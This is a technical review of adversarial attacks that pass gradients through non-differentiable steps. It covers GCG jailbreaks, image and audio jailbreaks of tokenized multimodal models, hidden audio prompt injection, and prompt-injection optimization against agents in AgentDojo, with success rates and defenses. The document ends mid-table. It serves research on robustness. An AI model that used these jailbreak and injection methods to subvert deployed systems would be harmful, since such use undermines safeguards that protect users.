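Shrinking a photograph from 256 to 112 pixels across samples it at a regular grid of points, and the effect of a finely detailed perturbation can depend on where those points fall. When the researchers moved the grid by half an output pixel, the standard attack's success rate fell by up to 55.5 percentage points. The second attack, which came from the same team and relies on broader patterns, lost at most 3.5. The published tests did not reveal this weakness because they reused the resampling step that the perturbations were optimized against. Similarly, testing a camouflage pattern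 in the renderer it was optimized in hid the effect of reflections.

TIP-IM, whose perturbations were optimized on aligned faces, showed the reverse. It succeeded 17.8% of the time in the whole-photograph test but 42.9% with alignment. The usual whole-photograph test therefore made the only method with a realistic evaluation look worse than it was.

A compression test confirmed that JPEG wasn't the cause. In the whole-photograph test, lowering the JPEG quality from 100 to 30 reduced the second attack's success rate from 93.2% to 92.0%. The standard attack's rate fell further, from 55.9% to 28.7%, but the main comparison used identical files and added no compression.

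Parlayıcı and colleagues fixed most of the problem without a learned surrogate. Rotation, scaling and cropping have simple derivatives once the landmarks are known, but the software that finds the landmarks does not, so they took its output as given and shifted the landmarks slightly at random during optimization. Aichberger and colleagues similarly held a screen parser's output fixed. LowKey, a 2021 tool, had already optimized through alignment, but later methods stopped doing this.

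The same pattern appeared in Face++, a commercial service. One set of protected pictures had a 72% success rate in the whole-photograph test, but Face++ failed to match only 13.1% of them, nearly the same as the 13.0% predicted from the aligned test. Optimizing through alignment raised success on Face++ by 27 percentage points for one attack and 43 for the other.

The size of the loss depends on how the test is run. The standard attack lost 36% of its protection instead of 56% when the researchers prepared images during the attack in the way each recognition model expected. The finding concerns people who want to avoid a match. For two published tools that make a face match someone else's, the researchers found no clear loss from alignment after they recalibrated the score required for a match.

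## Can gradients be carried through tokenization?

Tokenization turns the input into a list of whole numbers from a fixed vocabulary, whereas compression and camera processing alter a picture but still give the model a picture. A small change to the input therefore either switches some of those numbers or has no effect. Researchers have found several ways to get a gradient past this step, but an attack that works through a stand-in for the tokenizer can fail on the real one. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the success rate of one attack fell from 70% to zero when the real tokenizer was put back.

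### Tokens, embeddings and one-hot vectors

A language model uses each token's number to look up an embedding, a list of values that represents the token in all later calculations. An attacker with the model's weights can compute how the embedding should change, but can only choose from the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary.

A one-hot vector is another way to write the choice. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. If $v$ is this vector and $E_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, the lookup becomes a weighted sum:

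$$e = \sum_j v_j E_j$$

The sum is also defined for fractional weights, such as 0.7 for one token and 0.3 for another. It therefore has a derivative with respect to each weight, even though no real text corresponds to such a mixture.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used these soft mixtures to attack text classifiers. They treated the weights as probabilities, optimized them by gradient descent, and then sampled real tokens from them. The method cut one classifier's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. Some sampled texts may fail even when the optimization succeeds, so Guo and colleagues kept sampling until one fooled the real classifier or they reached a limit.

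### Using gradients only for suggestions

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), never feeds the model a mixture. It is a method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. GCG adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves the string one token at a time. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if token $b$ replaced token $a$:

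$$\Delta L \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, which can be badly wrong over such a distance. GCG therefore uses it only to make a shortlist of promising swaps at every position. It then runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss. Bian and Xie's optimizer similarly used its surrogate to propose steps, then checked them against the real function.

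Zou and colleagues compared GCG with Guo and colleagues' soft-mixture method on 100 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 99 with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while soft mixtures succeeded on 4 and 0. AutoPrompt, an older method that also tests its swaps but only at one position at a time, succeeded on 95 and 45. This suggests that testing real tokens accounts for most of GCG's advantage. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to soft mixtures, because Guo and colleagues designed their method for classifiers, which have only a few possible answers.

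GCG searches over token IDs, so it can still find a sequence that no user could produce by typing. For example, the GPT-4o vocabulary contains "cons", "istent" and "consistent". An attack might select "cons" followed by "istent", but the tokenizer always turns the resulting word into the single token "consistent". *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025), which gives this example, found that 99.5% of tokens in model-written text stay the same when converted to text and back. The rate may be lower for optimized strings, which look nothing like ordinary text.

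*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, checks the whole conversation for this problem. Earlier software checked only the attack string, so it missed tokens that merge with the text on either side. Fixing this and other tokenization errors raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, which had therefore looked safer than they were. But in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), converting each candidate to text and back before testing it did not noticeably change the success rate.

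### How a picture becomes tokens

Some models also convert images into tokens. The usual method is vector quantization, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) built into a neural network in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. An encoder network turns the picture into a grid of vectors. The tokenizer compares each vector $z$ with a fixed list of vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$, called a codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

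$$k = \arg\min_j \|z - c_j\|$$

In one experiment, a 128 by 128 pixel image became a 32 by 32 grid of whole numbers from 1 to 512. This conversion is rounding in many dimensions, so its derivative is again zero almost everywhere.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained the encoder with the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the codebook entry back to $z$. Copying is possible because the two vectors have the same length. In Meta's Chameleon models, which Rando and colleagues attacked, the language model uses the token number to look up a separate embedding in its own table. Each encoder vector has 256 values and each embedding has 4,096, so an attacker can't simply copy the gradient from one to the other.

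Many models that read images don't have this obstacle because they pass the encoder's vectors to the language model through a small differentiable network, without choosing tokens. *Janus-Pro* (2025) describes a model that both reads and generates images but uses image tokens only to generate them.

### The tokenizer shortcut

Rando and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to replace Chameleon's codebook lookup. They built two versions:

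- The embedding shortcut takes an encoder vector and directly predicts the embedding that the language model would have received.
- The 1-hot shortcut predicts a probability for each token, then uses the probabilities as weights in a soft mixture of the model's real embeddings.

The researchers trained both surrogates on the real tokenizer's outputs for a public set of images. The attack then changed an image's pixels by gradient descent until the model was likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. The image didn't have to look natural, so the researchers didn't limit the changes.

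The tests used 80 harmful prompts from a public benchmark, with a separate picture for each. Without an attack, Chameleon-7B gave a harmful answer to 2.5% of the prompts. The table shows the success rates with the shortcut in place and with the real tokenizer restored. GCG changes only the text, so it doesn't involve the shortcut.

| Attack | Shortcut in place | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% |
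| Picture, 1-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG | not applicable | 63.8% |

The paper concludes that pictures work better than GCG and need about a third of the computation. With the shortcut, pictures beat GCG by five or six prompts out of 80. With the real tokenizer, however, GCG beats one kind of picture by 13 prompts and the other by 51. The compute estimate also counts successes that relied on the shortcut.

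The results that use the embedding shortcut apply only to an attacker who can replace part of the model's software, and such an attacker has better options than an image. Rando and colleagues found that removing a "refusal direction" from the model's internal activity succeeded on up to 81.3% of prompts, while the best images designed to work on many prompts at once succeeded on 72.5%. The 72.5% figure, which appears in the paper's abstract, depends on the shortcut, so it is weak evidence of how well attacks work on an unmodified model.

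### Why the successes disappeared

A stand-in for a tokenizer can give the model inputs that the real tokenizer never produces. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings $-1$ and $1$, and the model misbehaves only when it receives a value between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. An equal mixture of the tokens gives 0, so the attack succeeds with the stand-in. It fails with the real tokenizer, which can only give the model $-1$ or $1$. The optimizer can still settle on such mixtures, because the loss computed through the stand-in is low.

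The embedding shortcut is especially prone to this because nothing keeps its output close to the real embeddings once the attack moves the picture away from the training images. The 1-hot shortcut always outputs a weighted average of real embeddings. When nearly all the weight is on one token, that average is close to something the tokenizer could have produced, which probably explains why many of its pictures survived.

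The 1-hot shortcut had a different problem. It usually gave the right token nearly all the weight, so the gradient for the others almost vanished. Rando and colleagues fixed this with a temperature setting that spreads the weight over more tokens, and tried six levels. At a fairly low level, success was about the same with the shortcut (34.7%) as with the real tokenizer (36.0%). The rates were 71.3% and 47.5%, respectively, at the level they chose (the figures in the table), 46.8% and 7.8% at the next level up, and 25.6% and 0% at the highest. Spreading the weight improved the gradient up to a point, but moved the model's input further from anything the tokenizer could return. The lowest level doesn't fit this pattern, with 12.9% through the shortcut and 0% on the real tokenizer.

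Rando and colleagues used the shortcut on both the forward and backward passes. BPDA would have exposed the false successes during optimization, although it would have made the attack harder.

### Other models and a defense

The images made for Chameleon-7B did not work on other models. They never succeeded on the larger Chameleon-30B, and on LLaVA-1.6, which reads images without tokenizing them, they raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one more prompt out of 80. GCG's text reached 6.3% on Chameleon-30B and 41.3% on LLaVA-1.6. The failure of the 1-hot images is better evidence that such images don't transfer, because the embedding shortcut's images also failed on their original model once the real tokenizer was restored.

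Rando and colleagues also attacked a version of Chameleon-7B protected by Circuit Breakers, a defense that changes a model's internal representations to prevent harmful output. They had trained the defense only on text, but it also stopped most of the adversarial images. Success fell to 0.0% for the 1-hot shortcut and 3.8% for the embedding shortcut, compared with 10.0% for GCG. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers optimized the attacks against the protected model, but later attacks did better against this defense.

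The defended model, however, often produced gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude answers full of special characters because the automatic judge sometimes counted them as harmful. An attack can therefore have a low success rate because it garbled the model's answers, not because the model refused.

### Attacking the features before the lookup

An attacker who only wants to confuse a model can ignore the lookup and target the encoder. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to move the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original values. When the vectors move far enough, their nearest codebook entries change. The attack needs neither the codebook nor the model that uses the tokens. On three image classifiers, it usually did nearly as well as attacks on the whole system, except when the allowed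 change to the picture was very small.

They also attacked whole systems, using the straight-through estimator to carry gradients through the lookup. Changing pixels by at most 2 levels out of 255 cut average accuracy from 77.3% to 4.0% for the model FuseLIP and from 84.1% to zero for classifiers built on the UniTok tokenizer. Retraining only the encoder on altered pictures raised average accuracy under attack to about 55% and 65%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5 or 6 percentage points.

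Changing the tokens isn't enough for an attack to succeed. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, even failed attacks on the original FuseLIP models changed about 125 of a picture's 128 tokens. Many codebook entries are presumably nearly interchangeable for the model.

Speech gives similar results. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, altered recordings to disrupt the features of several speech encoders at once. At full strength, the attack changed 99.9% of one tokenizer's tokens, while random noise with the same energy changed 56%. The difference in meaning was much larger. With the speech model HuBERT, noise led to an error rate of 10% of words, and the attack led to 193%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain extra wrong words.)

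The speech attack was also designed to work on unfamiliar systems, and Zhang and colleagues report strong results on open and commercial ones. They found that different encoders tend to be sensitive to changes in similar directions. These results are consistent with the poor transfer of Rando and colleagues' images, because garbling a recording is easier than making a model give a particular kind of answer.

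### Speech attacks that keep the real tokenizer

SpeechGPT, a model that takes spoken requests, turns sound into tokens by assigning each short stretch to the nearest of 1,000 reference points. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) attacks it in two stages. The first searches for a sequence of audio tokens that would make the language model comply with a harmful request. The second adjusts a recording until its features are closest to the reference points for those tokens. The distance to a chosen reference point is differentiable, so the second stage needs no surrogate. An automatic judge rated 60.3% of the attacks successful, compared with 5.3% for ordinary spoken requests and 17.0% for the best text jailbreak read aloud.

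*Audio Jailbreak Attacks* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used the same two stages but found the tokens without gradients, by trying replacements and keeping those with the lowest loss. The attack then adjusted the sound until the real tokenizer returned the chosen tokens. It succeeded against SpeechGPT 89% of the time across 60 questions. The two studies used different questions and ways of judging success, so the higher rate doesn't show that search works better than gradients here.

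Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimized through the tokenizer in a single stage in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their attacker is a third party who hides a change in a recording, such as a video's soundtrack, that a user later gives to a voice assistant. The attack is a form of BPDA. Its stand-in for the lookup is a soft mixture that gives nearby codebook entries more weight, roughly as follows:

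$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-\|z - c_k\|/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z - c_j\|/\tau)}, \qquad e = \sum_k w_k E_k$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, and the full method also adds random noise to the scores. The formula uses the model's own codebook and embedding table, so it needs no training. Rando and colleagues' attacker also had the model's weights and could have written a similar formula. The attacks in the two studies targeted different models for different purposes, so comparing them doesn't show how much a learned network adds.

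Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, four of which use audio tokens. Each altered recording had to work with 100 user instructions that the attacker hadn't seen. The intended misbehavior occurred more than 90% of the time on average on every model except SpeechGPT, where the rate was between 15% and 42%, depending on the type of misbehavior. Tokenization therefore gave the other three models that use audio tokens little protection.

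The paper attributes this to SpeechGPT's small vocabulary, since two of the other models have more than 16,000 audio tokens. A coarser tokenizer does leave an attacker fewer options, but SpeechGPT is the only small-vocabulary model in the test, and it differs from the rest in other ways. The higher success rates in the two jailbreak studies show that 1,000 tokens are enough for some attacks. The attackers in those studies controlled the whole recording, while Chen and colleagues' attacker had to keep the change hard to hear and couldn't control the user's instructions.

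The choice of soft mixture or straight-through gradient can also change how safe a tokenizer looks. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) used neural audio codecs to clean up recordings before speech recognition. These codecs quantize a sound, then quantize the remaining error over several rounds. Against attacks that ignored the codec, a moderate number of rounds gave the fewest wrong words. BPDA with the identity as its stand-in could make the defense look stronger than it was, and an attack with a softer version of the quantizer largely removed the advantage of a moderate number of rounds. For Sitawarin and colleagues' image transformations, however, the identity had been the better stand-in.

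## Can tool calls and program execution be given a differentiable stand-in?

Tools are harder to imitate than any of the steps covered so far. An agent's tool call might look up a record, send an email or run a program, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. Searches of preprints in December 2026 found no published attack on an AI agent that trains a differentiable surrogate for tool execution. The closest test comes from software testing, where researchers trained neural networks to imitate programs and still disagree about whether the gradients helped. Agent researchers mostly use simulated tools, which return text but no gradients.

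### Branches, state and feedback

Suppose a model $\pi$ has read observations $o_1, \dots, o_t$ and writes an action $a_t$, such as a command. The tool $T$ carries out the action, which may change the state $s$ of the outside world, and returns a new observation:

$$a_t = \pi(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad (s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = T(s_t, a_t)$$

An attacker who plants text in the first observation and wants to influence the state after ten actions would need a derivative through as many as ten tool calls, and through the model's choice of words before each one. A badly wrong derivative at any of these steps could spoil the overall derivative.

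A bank transfer tool shows why a surrogate's gradients are hard to get right. With $500 in the account, a request to send $499 succeeds, but a request to send $501 returns an error message that may lead the agent to try something else. If the agent instead sends $300 and then repeats the request, the second transfer fails, so the same input has produced two different outputs.

Unlike amounts of money, account numbers have no meaningful order, so a payment to an account one digit away from the attacker's is no closer to reaching the attacker. Smoothing helped with rounding because the averaged function rose steadily toward the next whole number. Averaging over nearby account numbers instead gives a function that is flat almost everywhere, with no trend for a surrogate to learn.

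Some tools also give different answers to the same question over time. *Firefly* (2026), which generates training data from real tools, cites weather and stock tools as examples.

### The nearest published attacks

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) uses gradients to write a tool description that makes an agent choose the attacker's tool. The gradients come from a substitute language model that imitates the agent's choice of tool, so the method doesn't need to imitate what happens when the tool runs.

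*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) trained a network on recorded demonstrations to model a robot's environment. The network predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its current readings and action. The attack uses gradients through this network and an imitation of the controller to choose a small change to the readings.

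The learned model may not need to be very accurate. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) attacked groups of controllers that jointly move a simulated robot. In one test, attacks using a model trained in a single pass over 200,000 samples were about as strong as attacks using models trained on a million. But few tool calls behave like a robot, whose readings and actions are lists of numbers and whose movements usually change only slightly when its commands change slightly.

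### A network that predicts a program's branches

Fuzzing looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Most fuzzers, including the widely used AFL, make random changes and keep any input that reaches new code. They measure progress in edges, the jumps from one block of code to another.

She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, used a neural network to guide the changes. The network reads a file's bytes and estimates, for each edge, whether the program will take it. The program's real answer is always yes or no, but the network's output moves gradually between 0 and 1 and therefore has a gradient. NEUZZ works in a loop:

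1. Run AFL for an hour to collect inputs (about 2,000 per program on average) and the edges each one reaches.
2. Train the network to predict the edges from the bytes.
3. Choose an edge and use the gradient to find the bytes that most affect the prediction for it.
4. Change those bytes by many different amounts, in both directions, and run the real program on the results.
5. Add the inputs that reached new edges to the training data, and repeat from step 2.

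As in GCG, the gradient only suggests changes, and running the real program shows which ones work. NEUZZ tries changes in both directions, so the gradient mainly identifies which bytes matter, which it can do even if its values are fairly inaccurate.

She and colleagues also tried a linear model, which ranks the bytes for a given edge in the same order for every input. With a million altered inputs, the linear model found 1,723 new edges in readelf, a program for inspecting executable files, while the network found 1,800 and AFL found 213. In the PDF software MuPDF, the linear model found 93, the network 260 and AFL 32. So for readelf, almost all the benefit came from a fixed ranking of the bytes.

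The main experiment ran each fuzzer for 24 hours on ten programs. The table shows how many new edges three of the fuzzers found in four of the programs, excluding those from AFL's first hour.

| Program | NEUZZ | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | 4,942 | 746 | 1,073 |
| libjpeg | 1,022 | 94 | 651 |
| MuPDF | 487 | 370 | 371 |
| zlib | 376 | 374 | 371 |

According to the paper's abstract, NEUZZ achieves three times as much edge coverage as the other fuzzers. Across all ten programs, it found 2.7 times as many new edges as AFL and 2.1 times as many as AFLFast. These counts leave out edges reached in the first hour, which makes the gaps look larger. In libjpeg, AFL had already reached 3,117 edges by the end of that hour. Including them brings the totals to 4,139 for NEUZZ and 3,211 for AFL, a lead of 29%. NEUZZ found 60 bugs, 31 of them previously unknown, while AFL found 29 in all.

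Another test used programs with planted bugs, each behind a check for four exact bytes. Guessing all four at once would mean searching about 4.3 billion combinations. NEUZZ found every listed bug in three of the programs and 1,582 of 2,136 in the fourth. The researchers had modified the programs so that the fuzzer could detect a match on each byte separately. It used the gradient to locate the first byte, then tried all 256 values for each byte in turn, which took at most 1,024 runs. The search became manageable largely because the modified programs revealed partial progress, which a bank's software doesn't do when it checks an account number.

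### A disputed re-evaluation

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, could not reproduce NEUZZ's advantage. They tested it on 23 programs and, because fuzzing is partly random, repeated each 24-hour run 30 times. AFL did better than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23. They attributed the difference from the original results to limits of the method, problems in its implementation and weaknesses in the earlier experiments. Their own version, Neuzz++, performed better than NEUZZ, but standard fuzzers still almost always beat those based on neural program smoothing.

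NEUZZ's network has outputs only for edges that some training input has already reached, so NEUZZ can't compute a gradient toward code that no input has reached. It has to find new code by varying inputs that reach known edges. The network's accuracy of about 95% is also weak evidence that it has learned what triggers rare edges, because a network can score well without learning this if most inputs take the same edges.

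In *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), NEUZZ's creators blame the re-evaluation's result on bugs in the 2023 test software, including errors in how it collected training data and counted results. After fixing the bugs, they found that NEUZZ outperformed AFL. However, their new test covered four programs with five runs each, and didn't include AFL++, a newer version of AFL.

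A third group examined NEUZZ and a related fuzzer on 28 open-source projects in 2022. *Evaluating and improving neural program smoothing based fuzzing* reports that their edge coverage "can be unstable". The gradients may therefore help with some programs, but there is no good evidence of the large, general advantage the original NEUZZ paper claimed.

Agents' tools would be a harder target. A fuzzer can record which edges a program takes, restart it from the same state and run it a million times. But an agent's attacker may see only the text that a remote service returns, and each call may change the state for the next one.

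### Language models that imitate tools

Agent researchers often need tool responses without the risk or expense of using real tools. ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the responses, so it can cover many kinds of tools without anyone programming them. But Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *ToolHazard* that such responses vary randomly, which makes tests hard to reproduce.

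Simulated responses can also be plausible but wrong. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 requests and responses from more than 7,000 online services. The paper scored MirrorAPI's answers from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the real responses.

| Simulator | Services in MirrorAPI's training data | New services, successful calls | New services, failed calls |
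|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10–15 | 13 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 12–16 | 19 | 8 |
| MirrorAPI | 74–86 | 36 | 90 |

MirrorAPI was much closer to the real services than the two general-purpose OpenAI models, which had no such training. Its score for successful calls fell by more than half on new services, but it still reproduced failures well, probably because error messages tend to follow standard wording. A simulator can fit a tool's documentation without behaving like the tool. On successful calls to new services, o1-preview was rated higher than MirrorAPI for following the documentation, but its answers were less like the real ones.

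The scores can understate a simulator's accuracy, because a simulator loses points for giving a different stock price even though the real service might also give a different one an hour later. They can also overstate it, because Guo and colleagues removed real responses that contradicted the documentation, which include some of the behavior that is hardest to predict.

Records of a tool's behavior help a great deal in simulating it. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared two ways of simulating 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 real interactions. Code written from the tools' observed behavior scored about three times as high on text similarity as a simulator that relied only on documentation. The documentation-based simulator tended to return generic errors instead of the server's specific error codes.

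*Firefly* mostly replays stored responses, and 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs. This limits coverage, because the simulator returns an error when a request differs in meaning from every similar one on record.

Simulated tool responses, even imperfect ones, may still be good enough to judge whether an agent completed a task. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judge recognized 96.7% of successes when the agent used real tools and 91.3% when it used simulated ones. The judge recognized 87.5% of failures in both cases.

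*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a more general simulator, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches and phone apps, with screens represented as text. Researchers can specify conditions, such as a disk that fills up during a software installation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training agents in the simulator produced larger gains than training them in real environments alone.

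Although MirrorAPI and Qwen-AgentWorld are neural networks, they return text, and gradients can't pass through the step that chooses each token. They were also evaluated on the quality of their text, which doesn't guarantee useful gradients.

### Test environments that run as programs

Another option is to write the tools as ordinary code. AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, simulates office software, banking, travel booking and team chat. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), it has more than 900 combinations of a harmless user task with an attacker's goal, and puts the attacker's text where untrusted content would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program inspects the environment to see whether, for example, the agent sent the email the attacker wanted.

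Code keeps track of state reliably. If an agent deletes a file, the file is gone the next time the agent looks, whereas a language model simulating the environment has to infer this from the conversation. But a simulated bank can follow its own rules perfectly and still differ from a real one. Writing environments by hand also takes a lot of work, which limits how many situations they cover.

Mou and colleagues automated this work with a language model that writes each environment as a program. One AI agent then tries the tools while another checks that they follow the rules, and the system discards environments that fail too often. The resulting benchmark has 28 environments and 512 tools, and its tasks take about 16 steps on average. The researchers started with 51 environments and kept only those where an attacker could plant text that the agent would read during its task.

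An attacker can use these environments to try different texts and compare which attacks work, but not to compute a gradient, which would show how a small change to the text affects the outcome.

### Stopping the gradient before the tool

Attacks on agents can still use gradients if they optimize only the model's next output. Suppose an agent has opened an email that contains the attacker's text. The email tool has already run, so its output is now a fixed part of what the model reads. If $x$ is the rest of the context and $\delta$ is the attacker's text, Hofer and colleagues look for

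$$\max_{\delta}\ P\left(y^{*} \mid C(x, \delta)\right)$$

where $C$ inserts the text into the email and $y^*$ is the output the attacker wants. This calculation involves only the model, so GCG can use the model's gradients. AgentDojo then runs the agent's tool calls and checks the final state.

Hofer and colleagues chose as the output $y^*$ a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the attacker's request. They didn't use the exact tool call because a small error can break its strict format. In a smaller comparison, the sentence worked better than the call.

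However, an agent can agree to send an email and then use the wrong address, or need several more steps to finish the job. The optimization doesn't account for these later steps. The final check catches such failures but provides no gradient to correct them. The gap between agreeing to a task and completing it can be large, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of computer-using agents.

The method also assumes that the attacker knows what other text the model will have processed. To relax this assumption, Hofer and colleagues optimized some texts across several tasks at once. In their experiments, a gradient-free search succeeded more often than GCG.

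## Do gradients through a stand-in beat search without gradients?

An attacker who can run the whole pipeline may not need a stand-in, because comparing the pipeline's scores on many altered inputs also shows which changes help. In attacks on images, this usually takes far more runs than following a gradient, and even a rough stand-in can halve the number of runs. In attacks on language models, search guided by another language model has mostly done better than gradients, although results from 2026 have narrowed the gap.

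### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to nudge one input value at a time. If $f$ is the loss, $\sigma$ is a small number and $e_i$ stands for a change to value $i$ alone, the slope for that value is about

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + \sigma e_i) - f(x - \sigma e_i)}{2\sigma}$$

Estimating a gradient this way takes two queries for each input value. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the size of a typical photograph from the ImageNet collection as about 270,000 values, so a single gradient would take 540,000 queries.

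A cheaper method nudges all the values at once, in $q$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$, and gives more weight to directions in which the loss changes more:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{f(x + \sigma u_j) - f(x)}{\sigma}\, u_j$$

For an input with $D$ values, Cheng and colleagues' analysis implies that the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is roughly $\sqrt{q/(D+q)}$. With $q = 50$ queries and $D = 270{,}000$ values, the cosine is only 0.014. Raising it to 0.1 would take about 2,700 queries at every step. The poor stand-in from the earlier example, whose gradient is 84 degrees off, already has a cosine of about 0.1, so it could replace thousands of queries.

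The advantage shrinks when the input is small. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked classifiers that read a list of measurements for each network connection. An attacker could directly control only 14 to 27 of these, so a 20-step attack that nudged each one once per step took 300 to 560 queries. Li ran the queries on a local surrogate made of decision trees, which don't supply gradients, and then tried the altered lists on language models. In all 27 settings, they fooled the models more often than lists from a greedy search that made one change at a time. Li altered only the measurements and didn't check that real traffic could produce them.

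Gradient estimates from queries can also work at non-differentiable steps such as rounding. If the input changes are large enough to cross some rounding thresholds, the average of the estimates approximates the slope of the smoothed loss, even though the exact gradient is zero.

### Breaking defenses by querying them

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used gradient estimates to attack defenses that hide their gradients. Their method, SPSA, randomly shifts every pixel up or down, compares the resulting loss with the loss from the opposite shift, and averages over many such pairs.

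One defense compressed each picture with JPEG before classifying it. Attacks computed on the classifier alone reduced the defense's accuracy to 15%, and SPSA, run through the real compression, reduced it to zero. Another defense, PixelDefend, adjusts each picture to make it more probable according to a generative model, a process so long that gradients vanish on the way back through it. SPSA cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

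Attacks on three other defenses in the study didn't require query estimates. One defense was a denoising network, which is differentiable, so PGD through the whole system cut accuracy from 75% to zero. Another randomly resized and padded images, and averaging gradients over the random choices was enough to attack it. The third detected improbable images, and adding its score to the attack's objective cut its detection rate from 99.7% to zero.

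When a system has useful gradients, PGD tends to be slightly stronger than SPSA and to need much less computation. A classifier trained to resist adversarial examples had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA, even though SPSA used 8,192 random probes in each of 40 steps. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise that if a gradient-free attack on an image classifier beats a gradient attack, the gradients are probably masked.

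### Using a surrogate to choose the queries

An attack computed entirely on a substitute model needs no queries, but it often fails on the target. Query attacks usually succeed more often but can need tens of thousands of queries per image, according to *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020). Cheng and colleagues combined the two by using the substitute's gradient as a prior, a first guess that the queries then correct. They drew each random direction as

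$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, w$$

where $v$ is the substitute's gradient, scaled to length 1, and $w$ is a random direction at right angles to it. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. A few extra queries show how well the substitute's gradient matches the target's, and a formula then gives the best $\lambda$. With 50 queries per step and 270,000 input values, it relies entirely on the substitute when the cosine is above about 0.019, and gives it no weight below about 0.002.

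The substitute was ResNet-152, an image classifier not trained to imitate the targets. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack. Each method succeeded on at least 97% of images.

| Target | Random directions | With the substitute's gradient | Coarse grid only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

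The substitute cut the number of queries by 43% to 61%, with the largest reduction on ResNet-50, whose design is similar to the substitute's. The much simpler "coarse grid" method achieved a good part of this reduction. It varies the image only in large blocks, which cuts the number of values to search from about 270,000 to 7,500. The substitute was most useful early in the attack, because its gradient matched the target's less closely in later steps.

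Cheng and colleagues also attacked a classifier protected by JPEG compression. Random directions succeeded on 41.5% of images, and adding the substitute's gradient raised this to 61.4%, although the substitute didn't model the compression. The coarse grid alone reached 70.4%, probably because JPEG preserves broad patterns, and combining it with the substitute's gradient reached 81.1%. SPSA, which had reduced the accuracy of Uesato and colleagues' JPEG defense to zero, succeeded on only 40.0% of images here, but this test capped the attack at 10,000 queries and used a different limit on the size of the change.

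### Search does better against agents

Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient method, GCG, with a search method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), on 80 of AgentDojo's pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. TAP needs only the target's responses. One language model writes candidate injections, a second scores the agent's responses, and the best candidates become the starting points for the next round.

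They optimized some injections for a single task and others, called universal, for a set of training tasks. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal. TAP attacked both models directly. GCG couldn't use GPT-5's gradients, so its GPT-5 results come from injections optimized on small open models.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
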